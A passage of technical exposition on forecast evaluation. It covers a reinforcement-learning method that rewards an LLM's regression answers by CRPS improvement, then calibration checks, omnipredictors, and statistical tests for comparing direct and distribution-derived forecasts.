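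*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's whole set of answers by its negative CRPS and rewards each answer by how much it improves that score. Suppose the outcome is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the set is 0.89. It would be 1.25 without the 8 and 1.00 without the 3, so the 8 earns a reward of 0.36 and the 3 only 0.11. Squared error would rank the 3 above the 8, because 8 is further from 5. The 8 earns more here because the other two answers are both too low, and including it brings the average to 5.

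The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on five real datasets. They sampled 12 answers per case in training and averaged 32 per case in testing. The table gives results for the running time of programs on a graphics processor and for three properties of molecules: their solubility in water, the energy released or absorbed when they dissolve, and their affinity for fat. A higher rank correlation is better, as is a lower root mean squared error.

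| Training method | Running time, rank correlation | Solubility, error | Dissolving energy, error | Fat affinity, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single numerical output, squared error | 0.23 | 0.893 | 3.460 | 0.946 |
| Text, cross-entropy | 0.61 | 0.881 | 2.755 | 0.820 |
| Text, squared-error reward | 0.60 | 0.878 | 2.561 | 0.822 |
| Text, distribution reward | **0.66** | **0.871** | **2.360** | **0.776** |

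The distribution reward reduced the error by about 8% for dissolving energy and 6% for fat affinity compared with the squared-error reward. For solubility, the difference was under 1% and not statistically significant. On the fifth dataset, which covers programs' memory use, the rank correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

In theory both rewards lead to the same mean, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from the training process. In this kind of training, a model learns by comparing its own answers, so it learns little once they are all alike. Throughout training on running times, the distribution reward kept the answers more varied, and they more often fell on both sides of the true value. But variety alone was not enough, since adding a bonus for variance or randomness to the squared-error reward brought little or no improvement.

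Park and colleagues also tried adding distributional outputs to the language model instead of having it write numbers as text. Outputs trained for a normal distribution or for quantiles reached rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.58 on running times, far above the single output's 0.23. Their errors on fat affinity were 0.907 to 0.920, slightly below the single output's 0.946. All of these outputs did worse than the models that wrote numbers as text.

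The distribution reward also produced much better intervals. After the same width correction was applied to every method, coverage of the 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for cross-entropy and 42 for the squared-error reward. For the two tasks on computer programs, the researchers also report absolute error, but they average the 32 answers. Their median would suit absolute error better and would need no further training.

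Using a model designed for the subject can matter more than any of these training methods. Uni-Mol, which uses the three-dimensional structure of molecules, had an error of 1.480 when predicting the energy change as a molecule dissolves. The best version of Qwen3-4B, which was given only a text description of each molecule, had an error of 2.360.

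## Checking the forecast and choosing between the two routes

The experiments do not show which method will do better on a new dataset, so a forecaster has to compare the two on her own data. A derived forecast also needs its own check, because the expected-loss rule relies on the predictive distribution being correct.

### What a derived forecast needs

Suppose a forecaster collects all the cases in which she stated one particular distribution F. If the outcomes in those cases follow F, and the same holds for every other distribution she states, then

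$$P(Y\le y\mid F)=F(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) calls such forecasts auto-calibrated. For yes-or-no outcomes such as rain, this means that it should rain on 30% of the days for which the forecaster stated a 30% chance.

An auto-calibrated distribution has no better use than the optimal point forecast. Let L be any loss, x̂(F) the optimal point forecast under F, and h(F) the output of any other rule that turns the stated distribution into a number. For each F, the definition of x̂(F) gives

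$$\mathbb E_F[L(\hat x(F),Y)]\le\mathbb E_F[L(h(F),Y)].$$

Under auto-calibration, an expectation under F is also the true average over the cases in which she stated F. Averaging both sides over all the distributions she states therefore gives

$$\mathbb E[L(\hat x(F),Y)]\le\mathbb E[L(h(F),Y)].$$

The proof's only assumption about L is that the optimum and the expected losses exist, so it applies to squared error, pinball loss and the stationer's contract penalty.

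But the result only compares rules that start from F. In one of Gneiting and Resin's examples, the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, and μ varies from case to case with a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knows μ and forecasts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Another knows nothing about the individual case and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are auto-calibrated, but their mean squared errors are 1 and 2. Adjusting the second forecaster's distribution can't reduce her error, but a direct forecast that uses any information about μ will beat her. So even a calibrated distribution still needs to be compared with a direct forecast.

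### Why one histogram is not enough

The usual check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. For a continuous distribution, this is F(Y), the predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the predictive distributions are right, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram of these values with peaks at both ends means the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

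An even PIT histogram does not prove that the individual distributions are right. As Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel point out in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, PIT uniformity is a property of all the cases together. Suppose a bakery stocks each branch to the 90% quantile of its demand forecast, and this covers demand on 82% of days in one branch and 98% in the other. Over the same number of days, the two branches average 90% coverage, but the first runs out too often and the second throws away too much bread.

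Gneiting and Resin give an example in which the cancellation is perfect. The outcomes are the same as before, and the forecaster knows μ, but her forecast is an even mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. One has mean μ, and the other has a mean 1.5 higher or lower, depending on a coin toss. Her PIT values are exactly uniform, but her mean forecasts are always 0.75 above or below μ, and their mean squared error is 1.56. When her mean forecast is 1, the outcomes average only 0.52, and when it is 2, they average 1.32. Replacing each mean forecast by the average outcome that follows it lowers the mean squared error to 1.35.

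### Calibration for a single number

A forecaster of a continuous outcome can rarely check auto-calibration in full, because she may never state the same distribution twice. If she reports only one functional, she can check a weaker condition, that her forecasts of that functional are calibrated. Her 90% quantile forecasts, for example, are calibrated if the 90% quantile of the outcomes is 50 among the cases in which she reports 50, and likewise for every other number she reports. The proof above then applies with the reported number in place of F, so no function of that number does better under any loss that is consistent for the functional. Using other features of her distribution, such as its skewness, might still improve the forecast.

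Auto-calibration guarantees this weaker property for means, quantiles and expectiles, but not for the variance. The forecaster who knows μ always reports a variance of 1, but the outcomes across all her forecasts have a variance of 2, because μ varies too.

A reliability diagram plots the forecasts against corrected values. Gneiting and Resin estimate the corrected values by assuming that a higher forecast never has a lower corrected value. They sort the cases by forecast and start with each outcome as its own corrected value. Wherever the values fall from one case to the next, they pool the neighbours and replace their values with the functional of the pooled outcomes. For example, suppose mean forecasts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 are followed by outcomes of 12, 25, 15 and 50. The middle two outcomes are out of order, so both are replaced by their mean, giving corrected values of 12, 20, 20 and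 50.

For means and quantiles, the corrected values have the lowest average loss on those data of any non-decreasing sequence, whichever consistent loss is used, so someone recalibrating a mean does not have to choose between squared error and QLIKE. With only four cases, the correction mostly fits noise.

The corrected values also split the average loss into three parts:

$$\text{average loss}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

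Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. Discrimination is how much lower the loss of the corrected forecasts is, and miscalibration is the loss that the correction removes. For the forecaster with the coin-toss error, miscalibration is 0.21, discrimination is 0.65 and uncertainty is 2, so the total loss is 0.21 − 0.65 + 2 = 1.56. Gneiting and Resin apply the split to two published forecasts of butterfly numbers, with mean squared errors of 0.262 and 0.224. Both are well calibrated, and the second has the lower error because it discriminates better.

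They recommend checking the PIT values first, since a gross failure there rules out the stronger kinds of calibration, and then checking the functional of interest. The Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts show why the second step matters. One quarter ahead, the PIT values fall partly outside the 90% band expected of a calibrated forecast, but the errors in the 75% quantile are minor. At horizons of four quarters or more, the Bank's forecasts have a higher average loss than a constant forecast chosen with hindsight.

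These checks need held-out data. If a direct quantile forecast includes an adjustable constant, fitting the formula automatically puts close to the right share of the training data below the forecast, so good coverage there is not evidence of calibration.

### One predictor for many losses

Calibration does not protect a forecaster from a rival who makes better use of the known facts. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, proposed a guarantee that does, and it does not require a correct model. Take a yes-or-no outcome Y, known facts z, a class 𝒞 of rival rules that turn facts into numbers, and a family ℒ of losses. A predicted probability p(z) is an omnipredictor with margin ε if, for every loss L in ℒ,

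$$\mathbb E\big[L(k_L(p(z)),Y)\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E\big[L(c(z),Y)\big]+\varepsilon.$$

Here k_L converts the probability into the optimal point forecast under L without using the data again. The predictor is the same for every loss, but the best competing rule can differ from one loss to another.

*Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives a retail example. A shop sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes from day to day. When the wholesale price is 30 cents, the best order is the 70% quantile of demand, and when it is 60 cents, the best order is the 40% quantile. The shop would need a separate model for each wholesale price to forecast these quantiles directly, whereas it would need to train an omnipredictor only once.

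The original method relies on multicalibration, a condition from research on fairness. The forecaster divides the cases into groups and predicts the frequency of "yes" in each. She refines the groups until any rival rule's forecasts have almost no covariance with the outcome within them. If the loss is convex, a rival can then do hardly any better within a group than the best constant forecast, which is the derived forecast. If the average size of the covariance is at most α and the slope of the loss never exceeds B, a rival can beat the derived forecast by at most 2αB on average, which is 0.02 when α = 0.01 and B = 1.

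This argument requires convexity. Suppose z records three fair coin tosses and the outcome is "yes" when the number of heads is even. No weighted sum of the tosses is correlated with the outcome, so predicting ½ every time satisfies the condition exactly. Yet the rule "say yes if there are at least two heads" is right in six of the eight equally likely cases. So a rival whose loss depends only on whether such a sum passes a threshold can beat the omnipredictor by a wide margin.

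Later methods cover more losses and need far less data. The table shows how the amount of data needed grows as the required margin shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Data needed grows like | Increase for a margin ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising one known loss | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Omniprediction, yes-or-no outcomes, best recent methods | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000 times |
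| Omniprediction, numerical outcomes, convex losses, a 2025 method | 1/ε^(17/3) | about 460,000 times |
| Omniprediction, yes-or-no outcomes, a 2023 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion times |

For the second row, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) first showed that learning a predictor that works for a very broad family of losses takes hardly more data than minimising one loss. But the predictor makes random choices, so two identical customers could get different forecasts. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) removed the randomness for proper losses, where reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removed it more generally.

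Numerical outcomes remain harder. The fourth row comes from *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025), whose predictors are also random. Computing time is another obstacle, because in the 2024 method for numerical outcomes it grows exponentially with the number of distribution summaries the predictor must supply. For a margin of 0.001, that number is on the order of 1,000 for general losses of limited slope and, up to logarithmic factors, 100 for convex ones. A forecaster who needs only one mean or one quantile has an easier problem, because Gibbs and Tibshirani's methods extend to every consistent loss for that target.

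The guarantee only compares an omnipredictor with the rules in 𝒞, so if those rules are all poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too. Including every possible rule in 𝒞 would require learning the true probabilities, and Gibbs and Tibshirani explain why that is infeasible. With ten known facts about each case and no assumption beyond a limit on how steeply the probability changes, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data.

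### Comparing the two on held-out data

When there is one target loss and an ordinary dataset, comparing the two routes directly is simpler. The forecaster trains a direct model and a distributional one on the same inputs and training data. She gives both the same number of tuning trials, because unequal tuning alone could decide a close comparison. She chooses each model's settings by target loss on validation data, then scores both models once by the same loss on separate test data.

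For each test case she subtracts the derived forecast's loss from the direct forecast's loss. Suppose she has 400 independent cases, the differences average 0.8 in favour of the derived forecast, and their standard deviation is 10. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{400}}=0.5.$$

The average difference is 1.6 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.8, so the direct forecast could still be slightly better. The same average difference would reach the 5% level with about 600 cases, because it would have to be 1.96 standard errors from zero and (1.96 × 10/0.8)² ≈ 600.

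Planning for 600 cases would be optimistic. If the true difference is 0.8, the observed difference will be smaller than that about half the time, so a test with 600 cases has only an even chance of success. An 80% chance requires about 1,200 cases.

Subtracting the losses case by case gives a smaller standard error because a difficult case usually raises both losses. If each method's losses have a standard deviation of 30, treating the two sets as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.1 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who compares many models should also use the validation data to pick one derived and one direct candidate before looking at the test data. With ten independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference appears significant at the 5% level.

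### When the errors are related

Time series need more care. The test period should come after the training period, as it will in use. The loss differences are also often correlated, because a cold spell or a promotion can favour the same method for days on end. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that allows for this. If γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart, the variance of their average is approximately

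$$\frac1n\Big(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k\Big),$$

where m is the longest gap at which the correlation matters. For forecasts h periods ahead, the usual choice is h − 1, since consecutive forecasts share h − 1 periods of surprises. Longer-lasting correlation needs a larger m.

Suppose the 400 differences come from consecutive days, and the correlation between them is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation. The sum in brackets is then three times γ₀. The standard error rises from 0.5 to 0.87, so the average difference is less than one standard error from zero. The forecaster would need about 1,800 days instead of 600 cases.

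Cases from the same day can be related too. If the 400 cases are 20 shops on each of 20 days, a heatwave may affect all the shops at once. A cautious forecaster averages the differences within each day and tests the 20 daily averages. She should also look at the largest individual differences, because if the result depends on two or three cases, the usual standard error is unreliable.

### What to do when the derived forecast loses

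The held-out data often suggest why a forecast went wrong.

| Result on held-out data | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile covers too few outcomes, whether the forecast is high or low | Stated spread too small, often from overfitting | Recalibrate by adding a constant |
| Quantile covers the right share overall but too few when the forecast is high | Spread does not grow enough with the forecast | Let the spread depend on the known facts |
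| Median is accurate but the mean is not | Wrong tail | Change the tail, or forecast the mean directly |
| Derived forecast is calibrated but the direct one wins | Distributional model misses useful information | Improve the inputs or the model |
| Both forecasts miss in the same direction | Conditions have changed | Retrain on recent data |

Suppose the derived 90% quantile covers only 84% of 400 independent outcomes. If the true coverage were 90%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the distribution is normal with the right mean, its standard deviation is about 22% too small. To recalibrate, the forecaster takes another held-out set, subtracts the quantile forecast from the outcome in each case, and adds the 90% quantile of these differences to future forecasts. This correction, Granger's constant shift, requires estimating only one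 number. Gneiting and Resin's correction can also repair errors that vary with the forecast, but it needs more data. With either method, the forecaster should fit the correction on different cases from those in the final test.

She can instead recalibrate the whole distribution by replacing each stated probability u with the share of past PIT values at or below u. This adjusts every quantile at once, but it corrects only errors that appear in the overall pattern of PIT values. It would not help the forecaster with the coin-toss error, because her PIT values are already uniform. If errors of this kind persist, changing the distribution family or its inputs is a better remedy than further correction.

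A mean that depends on the tail is harder to correct. The forecaster can calculate how much of the mean comes from the top 1% of her stated distribution. If that share is a third, the average outcome over 400 test cases will depend heavily on about four of them, making it too noisy to show whether the forecast is right. Recalibrating to that average would add its noise to every later forecast. Training directly on squared error avoids assuming a shape for the tail, but it relies on the same few outcomes. Records from similar products or earlier years may help more than recalibration or direct training.

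If the direct forecast is still clearly better after these repairs, she should use it for that loss. She can keep the fitted distribution for other losses, after checking the functional each one requires.
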